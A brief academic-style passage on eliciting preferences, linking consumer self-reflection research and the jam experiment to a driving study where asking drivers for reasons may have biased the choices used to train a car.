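Hauser, Dong and Ding, in *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences*, suggest giving consumers tasks that make them think about their preferences before they describe them in interviews or other unstructured conversations. This can still be compatible with the jam experiment, because practice at choosing between products may help people discover what they want, whereas asking for reasons leads them to whatever is easiest to say.

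Basu and colleagues asked drivers for a reason after each choice, so the reason could not affect the choice it explained. But after the first few pairs, drivers knew the question was coming and may have started to favour clips they could justify. This could also make their answers more consistent without bringing them closer to what the drivers would enjoy, and the pilot users' answers did appear more consistent. The drivers preferred the car trained with feature queries, which suggests that any distortion was not severe, although the same questions could have influenced that final judgement. Researchers could test this by training one car on choices from people who give reasons and another on choices from people who don't, then having both groups ride in both cars a few weeks later.
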